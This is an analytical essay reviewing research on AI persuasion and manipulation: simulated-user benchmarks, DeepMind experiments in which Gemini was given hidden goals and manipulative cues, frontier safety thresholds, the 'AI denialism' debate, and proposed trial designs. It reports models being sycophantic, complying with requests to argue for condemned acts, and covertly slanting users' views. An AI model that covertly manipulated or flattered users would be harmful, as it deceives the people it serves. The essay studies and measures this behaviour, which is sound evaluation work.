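The researchers also tried a "naive" persuader that repeated one sentence each turn, stating that the claim was true or false. This moved ordinary simulated users more than GPT-5's arguments did, by 8 to 10 points on average. On internet censorship, one user moved 89 points after the repeated sentence and less than one point after GPT-5's arguments. Against five leading models, the naive persuader ranked first with one type of ordinary simulated user and second with another. A developer relying on these users could easily misjudge which model is most persuasive.

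Moore and colleagues built an alternative simulated user that stores several related beliefs as probabilities and adjusts them after each argument. For example, the belief that short videos harm attention supports the belief that social media makes people stupid. With this simulated user, the naive persuader came last. A language model rated how human-like the conversations were on a 100-point scale. Conversations with this simulated user scored 81, real ones scored 80, and those with the ordinary simulated users scored about 64.

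But another language model may not be a reliable judge of what is human-like. In a stricter test, the researchers measured how closely each simulated user reproduced the beliefs of real people with similar starting views. The average errors were almost identical, at 14.3 points for the new version and about 14.5 for the others. The test also covered only one claim and 76 people. The evidence against ordinary simulated users is therefore stronger than the evidence for this replacement.

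Simulated users can also distort the measurement of attempts. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in a model's conversations with simulated users than with people. When Kowal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, its refusals on the condemned acts fell from 28% to 19% after they changed the simulated user from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro. This did not change their main conclusion that GPT-4o usually complied, but the choice of simulated user could matter when two models have similar scores.

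### Automated judges can disagree with people too

In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) had 13 students and nine versions of three language models debate British politics. An automated system applied formal rules of argument. A debater lost by accepting the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own; otherwise, the debate was a draw. Separately, 3,234 people compared excerpts and chose the more persuasive speaker.

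The language models took all nine top places in the human ratings but did much worse under the formal rules, where the students remained competitive. This may be because models trained to be agreeable concede too readily. Neither ranking measures influence, though, because the raters judged only how persuasive a speaker seemed. The raters also agreed with one another only weakly.

Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *This House Debates AI*, measured raters' opinions before and after the debates. Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 debates against experienced human debaters, and raters tended to move towards the side they had declared the winner. This suggests that human verdicts carry some information about influence, but raters who have just changed their minds will naturally think that the side they joined won.

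### When is a change of opinion acceptable?

A user who learns how ranked-choice voting works and then changes her mind may be better off, so a benchmark that counts every change of opinion as harmful would penalise good explanations. *DeliberationBench* compares a chatbot's influence with that of a Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. The organisers poll a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the poll again. Using this process as the standard avoids having to decide which opinion is right, and people who disagree about taxes may still agree that it is a fair way to change someone's mind.

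The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. They had 4,088 people each talk with one of six models about a set of these proposals or, in the control group, about travel. For each proposal, they compared the average change in opinion after the conversations to that in the original poll.

Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after conversations with chatbots, both for questions about American politics (p = 0.02) and for questions about AI (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such pattern. The six models did not differ clearly in their influence, so the benchmark can't yet rank them, but it might detect a future model that behaves very differently.

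However, chatbots did not match the Deliberative Polls in reducing polarisation. In the Deliberative Polls on American politics, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points on a 0–10 scale, but chatbots left it about the same. The researchers suggest that sycophancy may be the cause, but they did not test this. The difference may also arise because participants in a Deliberative Poll meet people who disagree with them.

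The researchers describe this standard as a test of the process by which people change their minds, but it measures only the direction in which opinions move. A chatbot would score well if it invented evidence for the proposals that gained support in the polls. Someone also has to choose the briefing materials and experts, and these could have the same slant as the chatbots if the chatbots learned from similar sources.

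Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out immigration because the relevant facts had changed, and a chatbot with newer information might rightly move people in the opposite direction from the poll. They accept that a chatbot's influence could sometimes be better than a poll's, and they advise against training models to match the results. Their data come only from the United States, and ideas of fair discussion may differ elsewhere. A poor match with the polls is therefore a good reason to examine a model more closely, but a model could still be manipulative even if its results match.

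### Google DeepMind's test with people

Google DeepMind tests its Gemini models for manipulation with human participants. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as steering people towards a risky investment fund. They told one version to use specific manipulative cues and the other not to deceive anyone. The control group read cards with slanted information.

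Afterwards, participants could act on their decision, for example by giving up part of a bonus. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and food supplements, so nobody could lose their savings or take a harmful supplement.

| Subject | Beliefs, compared with the cards | Actions, compared with the cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both versions had more influence | More people willing to sign a petition, no clear effect on donations |
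| Finance | Both versions had more influence | More people invested a bonus, no clear effect on seeking advice |
| Health | The manipulative version changed more minds, while the other strengthened fewer existing beliefs | No clear effect |

In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the manipulative version's replies contained at least one manipulative cue, compared with 8.8% for the other version. Yet the two versions influenced policy views about equally, so counting manipulative phrases can't replace testing with people.

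Results from one setting did not predict those from another. The model was most effective in finance and least effective in health, and participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company that tests a chatbot only on British political opinions therefore learns little about its effect on investors in India.

### Thresholds for release

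A test can affect a release only if the developer has decided which results are unacceptable. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for managing severe risks. The threshold covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) still described the threshold as "exploratory".

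That definition gives no number for "substantially", and it would be hard to choose one, because the effect of a single conversation doesn't determine the harm to a whole population.

Under the April 2026 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google tests a new frontier model before its first external release and sets an "alert threshold" below the main one to give early warning. If a model reaches the main threshold, Google assesses whether its safeguards have reduced the risk enough for release. It may consider whether competitors already offer similarly capable models with few safeguards, because one more would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasoned this way, they could all cross the threshold together.

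Later versions of a model need a full assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable. Kowal and colleagues found that willingness to argue for condemned acts rose and fell sharply between successive Gemini Pro releases. A version could therefore become much more willing to persuade without triggering a new assessment, although Google's other safety checks might catch the change.

Even a full assessment can be inconclusive. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google found that the model made more manipulative attempts than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more effective. Kowal and colleagues object that the odds of changing a participant's belief had roughly doubled since Gemini 2.5, though the error bars were too wide to show whether the increase was real. They conclude that Gemini 3 Pro is probably more effective. The doubling is the best estimate, but the true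 increase could be much smaller or zero. A larger experiment comparing both models could show whether effectiveness increased; the experiments with 10,101 people tested only Gemini 3 Pro.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which serves a similar purpose, originally tracked persuasion alongside risks such as cyberattacks. OpenAI's tests included two games, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, in which one model tried to get another to donate money or say a particular word. In April 2025, five months before Google added its threshold, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It said it would instead deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

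There is a case for monitoring, because the harm depends so much on who uses a model and how many people they reach. But monitoring begins only after release, and it works badly for covert persuasion that users don't notice or report. The revised framework also did not require a persuasion test before release, so a new model's system card (its safety report) need not include one.

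## Does dismissing AI output leave society unprepared?

OpenAI made a decision about the risk when it removed persuasion from its framework. Some commentators worry more about people who see nothing to decide because they think AI only produces "slop" or is "just autocomplete". Such phrases are a dismissive framing, meaning a description that implies AI output matters little. These commentators fear that people who accept this framing will do too little to prepare for AI's effects on work, politics and daily life.

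### The charge of denial

Louis Rosenberg, who runs the company Unanimous AI, made this argument in two essays in late 2025. In his VentureBeat essay, he says GPT-5 got mixed reviews that summer, mostly from casual users. Pundits then declared that AI progress was slowing, that the industry was a bubble and that its products were slop. Rosenberg believes the public accepted this because people can't face losing their "cognitive supremacy". He calls denial the first stage of grief and the talk of a bubble a defence mechanism.

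Rosenberg argues that this denial hides a danger he calls the AI manipulation problem. Assistants built into phones and glasses could track a person's expression, voice, posture and breathing throughout the day. They could learn how that person reacts and choose the arguments, or even the on-screen face, most likely to persuade them. The user would learn nothing from the assistant's friendly face, because it would not reflect any real feeling. Rosenberg concludes that denial won't prevent this manipulation and will only leave people less prepared for it.

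Parts of this are plausible. Language models already score higher than people on written tests of emotional intelligence. But in the *Science* study, personalising the conversation added very little to its effect. Those chatbots had only typed information, so personalisation might have more effect with cameras and microphones, though this is still a prediction.

In *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk identifies three kinds of denial in press coverage of AI. The first is that chatbots are incompetent, which he considers plainly false. The second is that a chatbot is merely a "stochastic parrot", which repeats patterns in language without understanding them. He considers this beside the point. The third is that AI will have little economic impact, since the promised gains in productivity haven't appeared. He replies that firms need years to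 reorganise around a powerful technology. In medicine, for example, he says strict rules and the interests of doctors have kept practice much the same even though chatbots now do well at diagnosis.

These claims are worth separating because a person can believe one without the others. A translator might think a chatbot understands nothing and still expect to lose her job to it.

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* makes this charge against American left-wing intellectuals. It quotes *The Nation*, *n+1* and other magazines that describe chatbots as word predictors or pattern matchers. It also explains that this view could lead to inaction, because people who think AI is fake see nothing to do except expose it, and those who expect the bubble to burst soon see no need to do even that. In autumn 2025, *n+1* predicted that improvement would stall, a few weeks before Gemini 3, GPT-5.1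 and Claude Opus 4.5 were released.

### What the critics reply

Transformer calls Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, the person most responsible for the autocomplete view. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, Bender (2026) answers Rosenberg's other essay, which appeared in Big Think. She points out that he argues against "pundits" and "influencers" without naming any. Her main objection is that the word "denialism" makes opponents of AI sound frightened or ill-informed, when they have considered and rejected the industry's premises that AI is a single thing, that it is inevitable and that it will bring unlimited productivity.

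Bender also denies that critics have left the conversation. She and Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con* to draw attention to the harm companies do in making and selling these systems. She mentions activists who oppose giant data centres, labour organisers who resist technology imposed on workers, and artists who fight the unpaid use of their work. She wants to help shape the regulation of data and labour.

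These steps count as preparedness here because they are observable and people take them before AI's effects arrive. They come from the side of the debate that uses the most dismissive vocabulary. Bender, for example, has suggested replacing "artificial intelligence" with "mathy maths". People can evidently dismiss AI's abilities and still prepare for its effects.

However, dismissive framing may change which effects people prepare for. Bender and Hanna write that AI won't replace people's jobs but will make them much worse. A union that believed this would bargain over working conditions, and might neglect members whose jobs were about to disappear. None of the campaigns Bender lists deals directly with chatbots that persuade people or encourage attachment. Rosenberg's thesis is therefore easier to defend in a narrower form, that dismissive framing leaves people prepared for some effects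 but not others.

Bender is less convincing on testing. Ethan Mollick, a business school professor, has asked critics to try AI on the hardest tasks instead of giving up on it early. Bender answers that it isn't her job to test products for technology companies. That is a reasonable choice for one scholar, but somebody independent has to test them. Researchers ran experiments to learn that chatbots can shift political attitudes, and they could not have worked out the size of the effect by analyzing how the models work.

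Richard Stevens raises a different objection in Mind Matters' *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?*. He says Rosenberg confuses denial, a common reaction to bad news, with denialism, the systematic rejection of established facts. Someone who claimed that nobody uses language models would be a denialist, but most critics don't claim that. Stevens is largely right, because "slop" is a judgement about quality and "bubble" is a forecast about investment, and neither contradicts an established fact. But his defence doesn't cover Mounk's first group, because anyone can check whether a chatbot can translate a letter.

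Explaining opponents' views by their hopes or fears is also too easy, and it doesn't settle whether dismissive framing reduces preparation. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens suspects that even a moderate position on AI is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. One could equally say that Rosenberg has a commercial interest in people taking AI seriously, yet he took the side against AI in a public debate in 2026, according to Voices of VR.

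### AI as a normal technology

The moderate position comes from *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Narayanan directs the Princeton centre that tested ChatGPT's memory feature. The two reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species that could suddenly save or destroy humanity. They write that calling AI normal "is not to understate its impact", because they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

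Narayanan told Mounk in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* that many bottlenecks lie between a more capable model and an effect on the economy. He expects the transformation to take decades, and he wants individuals, businesses and policymakers to take it seriously. Mounk was sympathetic, though he said that something on the scale of electricity still seems fairly abnormal. They disagree less than the titles of their essays suggest, since Mounk's example from medicine is such a bottleneck.

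Narayanan (2026) gave a more recent version in *What will be left for us to work on?* at a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July. He said the framework holds unless there is a sharp break with the past, such as AI systems building better AI systems (recursive self-improvement). He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't expect any laboratory breakthrough to put everyone out of work at once. He does expect jobs to change radically. In October, The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) introduced him with the same basic case, that AI is similar enough to past revolutionary technologies for history to be a guide.

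The argument about bottlenecks applies better to jobs than to influence. A hospital must change its procedures and retrain its staff before AI alters how it treats patients. But a chatbot company can change how its product talks to all its users at once, as OpenAI did by accident when an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. People who expect AI to transform the professions slowly shouldn't assume they also have decades to prepare for its emotional effects.

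Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects to the framework from the other side. In a talk on AI in education in November, she said that stories of doom, abundance and normality all present technology as moving in a fixed direction, so that people can only adapt. She prefers to ask who has the power to decide. A school can also prepare by keeping chatbots out of its classrooms, but discussions of "preparation" often leave out refusal. Watters says that AI doesn't work as advertised but is still a major societal problem.

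### Three steps in the argument

Rosenberg's thesis depends on three claims:

1. Dismissive framing lowers people's expectations of AI's effects.
2. People with lower expectations prepare less.
3. AI has serious effects anyway.

All three would have to be true for dismissive framing to leave society unprepared. Many people also defend it with a claim about how the technology works, which is worth examining first.

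### "It only predicts words"

The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from a 2021 paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They described a language model as a system that strings words together according to probability, without reference to meaning. They also warned that people could be misled because they tend to see intent and meaning in any fluent text, even text that has neither. For example, extremists could use a model to fill message boards and make potential recruits feel surrounded by like-minded people. People who now use the phrase as a reason for indifference leave out this warning about influence.

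Describing a chatbot as a word predictor doesn't establish whether it changes its users a little or a lot. Every chatbot in the *Science* study predicted words, but some changed attitudes far more than others, so this shared feature can't explain the differences. Transformer compares dismissing AI output on this basis to a claim once common among people who doubted climate change, that carbon dioxide can't matter much because it makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere. The figure is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the gas strongly absorbs infrared radiation.

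"It predicts words" is also an incomplete description of a modern chatbot. As Transformer notes, later training rewards a model for responses that people prefer, and newer models also learn to work through problems step by step. The chatbot still produces one word at a time, but people's preferences have helped determine which words.

It is quite possible to accept the autocomplete account and still expect large effects. Askitas (2025), in *Notes on a World with Generative AI*, does both. He is a labour economist, and he compares language models to the autoregressive models that economists use for forecasting. The simplest version predicts the next value in a series, such as a share price, from the last one:

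next value = constant + weight × last value + random error

A language model does the same with words, using a vastly more complicated formula. Askitas infers that it is bad at anything truly new, just as a forecast based on Volkswagen's past share prices would have missed the crash after its emissions scandal. He still expects serious disruption in office work. For example, if AI does the simple tasks that beginners learn from, a profession may later run short of experts. He sees "two mirrored errors" in the public debate, where people overestimate what language models are and underestimate or misjudge what the models change.

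The word "slop" has a similar weakness, because poor text can still be persuasive. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief in conspiracy theories even though most of its claims were false.

### Does the framing lower expectations?

Dismissive framing is popular. Transformer cites a social media post with more than 70,000 likes that says ChatGPT merely "autocompletes sentences". The likes show that people agree with this description, but not that it changed their expectations, because people who already thought AI was overrated would also like the post.

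Dismissive words like "slop" also don't always suggest a small effect. An illustrator who complains about slop may be afraid that low-quality work will flood the market and push down her fees.

Narayanan's experience gives the claim some support. He says people assume they know what "normal" means and so misunderstand the framework. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) had to explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that anyone drawn to the framework by disappointment with GPT-5 may not have understood it. A mild word can apparently leave some readers with lower expectations than the writers intended. But this evidence is anecdotal, and those readers may have had low expectations to begin with.

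Some anecdotal evidence points the other way. Alex Bores, a New York state politician who campaigned for Congress on regulating AI, told Transformer that the people who approach him are worried about what AI can do rather than dismissive of it. People who approach a politician known for regulating AI are hardly typical, but his account suggests that the magazines' view hadn't won over everyone on the left.

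### Do people with lower expectations prepare less?

The claim that dismissing AI output leaves society unprepared is the most important step in the argument and has the least evidence. Rosenberg asserts it, but neither he nor Mounk cites a study that measured it.

Rosenberg's own figures also weaken his claim that society fell into denial about AI in 2025. He cites a Deloitte survey in which 85% of organisations had increased their investment in AI that year and 91% planned to do so again in 2026. He uses these figures to show that AI is not a bubble, but they also suggest that most of these organisations think AI matters, even though buying it isn't the same as preparing for its effects.

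The most specific evidence comes from Transformer, which cites an American Association of Political Consultants finding that 44% of Republican consultants use AI for work every day, compared with 28% of Democratic ones. This gap is consistent with the idea that a dismissive culture on the left puts it at a practical disadvantage, but differences in the consultants' age, clients or kind of work could explain it equally well. The figures also don't measure what either group thinks of AI, so a Democratic consultant who avoids it may consider it dangerous rather than trivial.

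High expectations don't reliably lead to preparation either. Mounk is convinced that people underestimate AI, but he admits he finds it hard to act on that belief. Most articles in the magazine he publishes don't mention AI, and the ones that do often attract few readers. Even OpenAI, which has no reason to think of its models as mere autocomplete, stopped requiring a test of their persuasiveness before release.

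High expectations of AI can also lead people to prepare for the wrong future. Narayanan describes two responses to anxiety about jobs. People who expect AI to replace them try to get rich before their skills lose their value, while those who expect it to make them more productive develop skills that complement it. If the second group is right, the first will have missed what he considers the best time in history to learn. If the first group is right, the second will be poorly prepared too, so preparation depends on whether expectations are correct as well as whether they are high.

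None of this rules out an effect from dismissive framing. It could easily make a school slower to discuss chatbots with parents, or a government slower to pay for research. To find out whether it does, researchers would need to assign the framing at random and observe what people do.

### Work

The effects on work are easier to see in how people do their jobs than in how many jobs there are. Askitas cites a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn in which 75% of knowledge workers around the world used AI at work. Of these, 78% brought their own tools, often without formal support or oversight from their employer:

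0.75 × 0.78 ≈ 0.59, or about 59% of all knowledge workers

Both companies profit from the use of AI at work, so they have an interest in making it look inevitable. The figures are also two years old.

Evidence that AI has eliminated jobs is more disputed. Mounk says that programmers, once very highly paid, have become more likely to be out of work than recent graduates in art history or philosophy. AI is one possible reason, but a large number of new graduates or a general fall in hiring could also explain this. He also acknowledges that the wholesale disruption of office work had not happened when he wrote. In a June 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI had not replaced software engineers and would not.

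Individual workers seem to have prepared faster than their employers. The same survey suggests that one reason is workers' reluctance to disclose their AI use, which has little to do with denial. Among people who used AI at work, 52% were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, and 53% worried that using it made them look replaceable. Employers can't train workers to use a tool safely if they don't know the workers are using it.

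This suggests another way dismissive framing could do harm. If colleagues call everything made with AI "slop", people have one more reason to hide how they work, and managers then underestimate how much has already changed. The survey didn't test this, but it could happen even if nobody is in denial.

There are some signs of more deliberate preparation. In *at a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list essays that apply their framework to particular occupations, including one from February 2026 on why AI won't automatically make legal services cheaper. Narayanan says that software engineers and AI researchers were the first to face the question of how to adapt. They know the technology better than almost anyone, yet he describes great anxiety among them, so even accurate knowledge of AI doesn't tell people what to do about their careers.

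### Politics

In politics, the third step of the argument is in doubt because the measured effects outside experiments are small. Kalla's covert chatbot barely changed its users' views in eight weeks, and there was no sign of a large effect from AI advertising in the 2026 midterms. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly concluded in 2024, after looking at 78 election deepfakes, that political misinformation isn't an AI problem.

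If the effect stays small, the left will have lost little by ignoring it, and Democratic consultants will have little reason to regret their lower use of AI.

Transformer's stronger argument is that a movement that dismisses AI could lose influence over AI policy, even if chatbots never changed a vote. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who believes that the first people to take up a big problem set the terms on which everyone else discusses it. This is plausible, but Transformer itself reports that left-wing politicians are more alert to AI than left-wing intellectuals are. Bernie Sanders has complained that Congress hardly discusses AI, and an adviser to Zohran Mamdani wants every candidate to have an aggressive plan for regulating it.

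One way lawmakers have prepared is by including provisions for labelling AI-generated material in the European Union's AI Act and several bills in the United States. Researchers have tested whether such labels protect people from influence.

### Daily life

The effects on daily life are better documented, at least in experiments. Warm chatbots increase users' attachment to them, and sycophantic ones make people less willing to make up after a quarrel. Case reports suggest that heavy use can worsen delusions, although they can't establish the cause.

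Much of the work to protect users has come only after the harm occurred. OpenAI, for example, withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o after people had started using it.

Dismissing AI output could have contributed to this. A parent who thinks of ChatGPT as a homework tool that makes things up may not ask whether a child talks to it at night. But many of the users in the case reports trusted the chatbot far too much, and they might have been safer if they had thought of it as autocomplete.

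### Would more scepticism protect people?

This suggests a rival hypothesis, that hype is the greater danger because it makes people trust chatbots, while scepticism protects them. Trust correlated with persuasion in the conspiracy experiments and with dependence in the four-week trial of text and voice. Both correlations fit this hypothesis, but neither study assigned trust at random.

Research on AI literacy, or how much people know about AI, gives the hypothesis some further support. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who know less about AI are usually more open to using it. AI seemed more magical to them, and they felt more awe when it did something that appeared to require human qualities. Differences in how capable they believed AI to be did not explain their greater openness. Explaining that a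 chatbot predicts words might take away some of that magic, but it might also make people less interested in learning to use AI, which would be a loss if they need it at work. An explanation may also not be enough to remove the magic, as it reportedly wasn't for many of ELIZA's users.

A mild way to encourage scepticism is to tell people that AI wrote what they are reading. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* describes an experiment, published in *PNAS Nexus*, in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments on topics such as paying college athletes and importing medicines. Some participants were told that an expert AI system had written the argument, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

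Support for the policies shifted by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no meaningful difference, even though more than 90% of those who saw a label believed it. The labels also didn't clearly change whether people considered the argument accurate or intended to share it.

The experiment could have missed a small effect. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 534 people, and chance alone could shift the difference between two groups by 0.12 SD, or about three points if the SD was 25. The experiment also didn't test dismissive framing, because the label described the AI as an expert. Readers might react differently to an argument labelled as the output of an autocomplete program.

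Warnings about persuasion work better than labels. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, by Reed Orchinik and David Rand, appeared in September 2026 and had not yet been peer reviewed. Participants in one experiment discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, and those in the other discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasise one side of an issue.

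With every warning included, the chatbot's effect fell by an estimated 48% (interval 37% to 60%). Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference. Trust in generative AI as a whole fell by only 0.8 points out of 100 (interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7). The warning therefore made people more careful in this conversation without clearly reducing their trust in AI in general.

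"About half" is less certain than its interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the reductions in points instead of percentages, the result was 2.1 points (interval 0.7 to 3.4). People without a warning had moved 8.4 points on average:

2.1 ÷ 8.4 = 0.25, or a quarter

This isn't a proper estimate either, because the two averages weight the topics differently and the figure of 8.4 has an interval from 0.5 to 16.3. But the warnings may have been proportionally less effective on the topics where the chatbot was most persuasive. They probably do offer some protection, though how much is uncertain.

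These results only partly support the rival hypothesis. The warning encouraged scepticism about a chatbot's aims rather than its abilities. It told people that a chatbot can be persuasive and may have "motives" (a word Bender would presumably reject) beyond providing accurate information. "It's just autocomplete" suggests almost the opposite, that nobody with a purpose is on the other side and so there is perhaps nothing to guard against. Someone who believes this could overlook the company or campaign that wrote the chatbot's instructions.

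General distrust would also have a downside. Chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, but they couldn't do this for users who discount everything a chatbot says. Orchinik and Rand tested their warnings only on political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, so nobody yet knows whether the same warnings would make people resist a chatbot that was right.

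## Experiments that could settle the open questions

Many disagreements, such as whether Kalla's covert chatbot made weak arguments or just rarely argued, persist because nobody has run an experiment that could resolve them. Four experimental designs could settle most of them. Universities could run much of this work with enough money, but they can't study rare harms without the companies' help.

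### How many people it takes

A small effect is easily lost among the ordinary differences between people. Researchers therefore try to recruit enough participants to have a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. This chance is called power. Detecting an effect usually means passing a two-sided 5% test, in other words finding a difference so large that chance alone would produce one like it, in either direction, less than one time in 20. For two groups of equal size:

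people per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% test and the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the effect is in standard deviations. For an effect as small as the one in Kalla's field experiment:

15.7 ÷ 0.034² ≈ 13,600 people per arm

Asking for people's attitudes beforehand reduces this number. If the first and last answers correlate at 0.8:

13,600 × (1 − 0.8²) ≈ 4,900 people per arm

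The correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. It was 0.94 in *The AI's Poker Face*, but those answers were only minutes apart. If the correlation fell to 0.6 over several months, the trial would need about 8,700 people per arm.

Even with a correlation of 0.8, Kalla's study, with groups of about 1,050 people, had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was 0.07 SD or larger, about twice the effect he estimated.

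### Slant and frequency in ordinary use

To distinguish weak arguments from rare ones, researchers would have to vary the chatbot's slant independently of how often the subject comes up. Participants would get a free chatbot subscription for six months and be randomly assigned one of four versions. Two versions would discuss a certain economic policy only when the user mentioned it, one even-handedly and the other with a slant against the user's initial view. The other two, again one balanced and one slanted, would also bring up the policy about once a week, for example when the user asked for the news. The balanced version that brings up the policy is necessary because thinking about a policy every week could change someone's mind without any slant.

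The slanted versions would select and emphasise true facts, so nobody would be shown invented evidence for six months. The researchers would also measure each person's dose by counting how often the policy came up and how many checkable claims the chatbot made for each side. Surveys give only a rough idea of how often the policy would come up. According to CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), between 8% and 40% of American adults have used AI for election information, depending on how the question is worded. A single economic policy presumably comes up much less often than elections in general.

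The main outcome would be participants' attitude toward the policy, measured on a 0–100 scale at the start, after two and six months, and three months after the subscription ended. Researchers would ask about 20 other policies too, so that participants couldn't easily guess which one was being studied. They would also offer participants a real petition to sign, since a chatbot's effect on attitudes poorly predicts its effect on behaviour.

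| If this is true | Effect of slant when the chatbot waits | Effect of slant when it raises the policy weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Covert arguments are strong but rare | Close to zero | Clearly larger |
| Covert arguments are weak | Close to zero | Still close to zero |
| Influence builds up as users come to trust the chatbot | Grows between months two and six | Grows faster |

With 4,900 people finishing in each of the four arms, the trial could detect a slant effect of 0.034 SD at either frequency. The difference between those two effects would have to be at least 0.048 SD for the trial to detect it, because the estimate combines the random error of all four arms. If a fifth of participants dropped out, 24,500 would have to start for 19,600 to finish. At $20 a month each, their subscriptions alone would cost about $2.9 million.

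The product itself could also change within six months. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that Princeton researchers repeated their audit of ChatGPT about a week after the midterm elections. The share of answers to requests for voting advice that cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information, had fallen from 78% before the election to zero. ChatGPT also named a better-matching candidate in 34 of 616 answers, up from two of 576. The later questions asked whom the user *should have* voted for, which may explain part of this increase. A long trial would therefore have to keep the same model throughout, or at least run a fixed set of questions through every version each week.

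*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month field experiment to test whether unrestricted chatbot use shifts political attitudes. It compares two predictions. Chatbots might moderate users' views by encouraging them to deliberate, or they might make those views more extreme by mirroring them. To test this as well, the trial described here would need some groups using chatbots that slant in each direction, because a chatbot that always opposes the user can't show what happens when a chatbot agrees.

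### Effects too small to matter

To support the sceptical position, researchers need an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect is too small to matter. Finding no significant difference between the slanted and balanced groups wouldn't show that the slant was harmless, since a trial with 50 people would probably find none even if the slant had an effect.

They first choose a margin, the smallest effect that they would care about. The effect passes the test if its whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. For the trial of slant and frequency, a reasonable margin might be 0.07 SD in either direction, or just under two points on a 0–100 scale with an SD of 25. With 4,900 people per arm, the interval would extend about 0.02 SD either side of the estimate:

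- An estimate of 0.00 would have an interval from −0.02 to 0.02, so any effect would be too small to matter.
- An estimate of 0.034 would have an interval from 0.014 to 0.054, so the effect would be real but smaller than the margin.
- An estimate of 0.10 would have an interval from 0.08 to 0.12, and the sceptics would be wrong.

If the baseline correlation in Kalla's experiment was also 0.8, his 90% interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.08. That range would include both zero and effects beyond the margin, so his experiment could not settle the question by this standard.

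The choice of margin is partly political, because an effect that hardly matters for one user could still matter in a close election. People who disagree about the risk should therefore agree on the margin before anyone sees the results, and preregister it by publishing the hypotheses, outcomes and analysis plan in advance. Otherwise researchers may be tempted to pick a margin just wide enough to contain the result, or to report only the outcomes that came out as they hoped.

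### Taking the assistant away

In a trial of emotional effects, researchers can't randomly choose who starts using a chatbot, because most of the people they should study already use one. Social media researchers solved the same problem by paying users to stop. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random share of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those people spent more time with friends and family, and their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, but they knew less about the news.

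Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did the same with AI. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses.

Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group, and the gap was 0.16 SD two weeks after the experiment ended. People in this group also saw others in person more often (0.18 SD). Some asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues instead of using ChatGPT. The researchers found no clear effect on mood, general well-being or time spent working. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more, but the effect didn't depend on how many minutes a day they had used it.

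This is the best evidence so far that everyday AI use can make people lonelier, and the evidence came from people who mostly didn't use AI for company. But the effect is uncertain. The reported p-value implies an interval from about −0.19 to −0.01 SD, and the researchers chose a sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 SD, three times the one they found.

Uneven dropout is a bigger concern. By the end, 86% of the 14-day group remained, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the extra people who stayed in the 14-day group were its least lonely members, leaving them out would raise that group's average loneliness by about 0.25 SD, more than enough to reverse the result. This is the worst case, and an analysis that adjusted for dropout gave estimates similar to the original ones. Still, the result depends on assumptions about the people who left.

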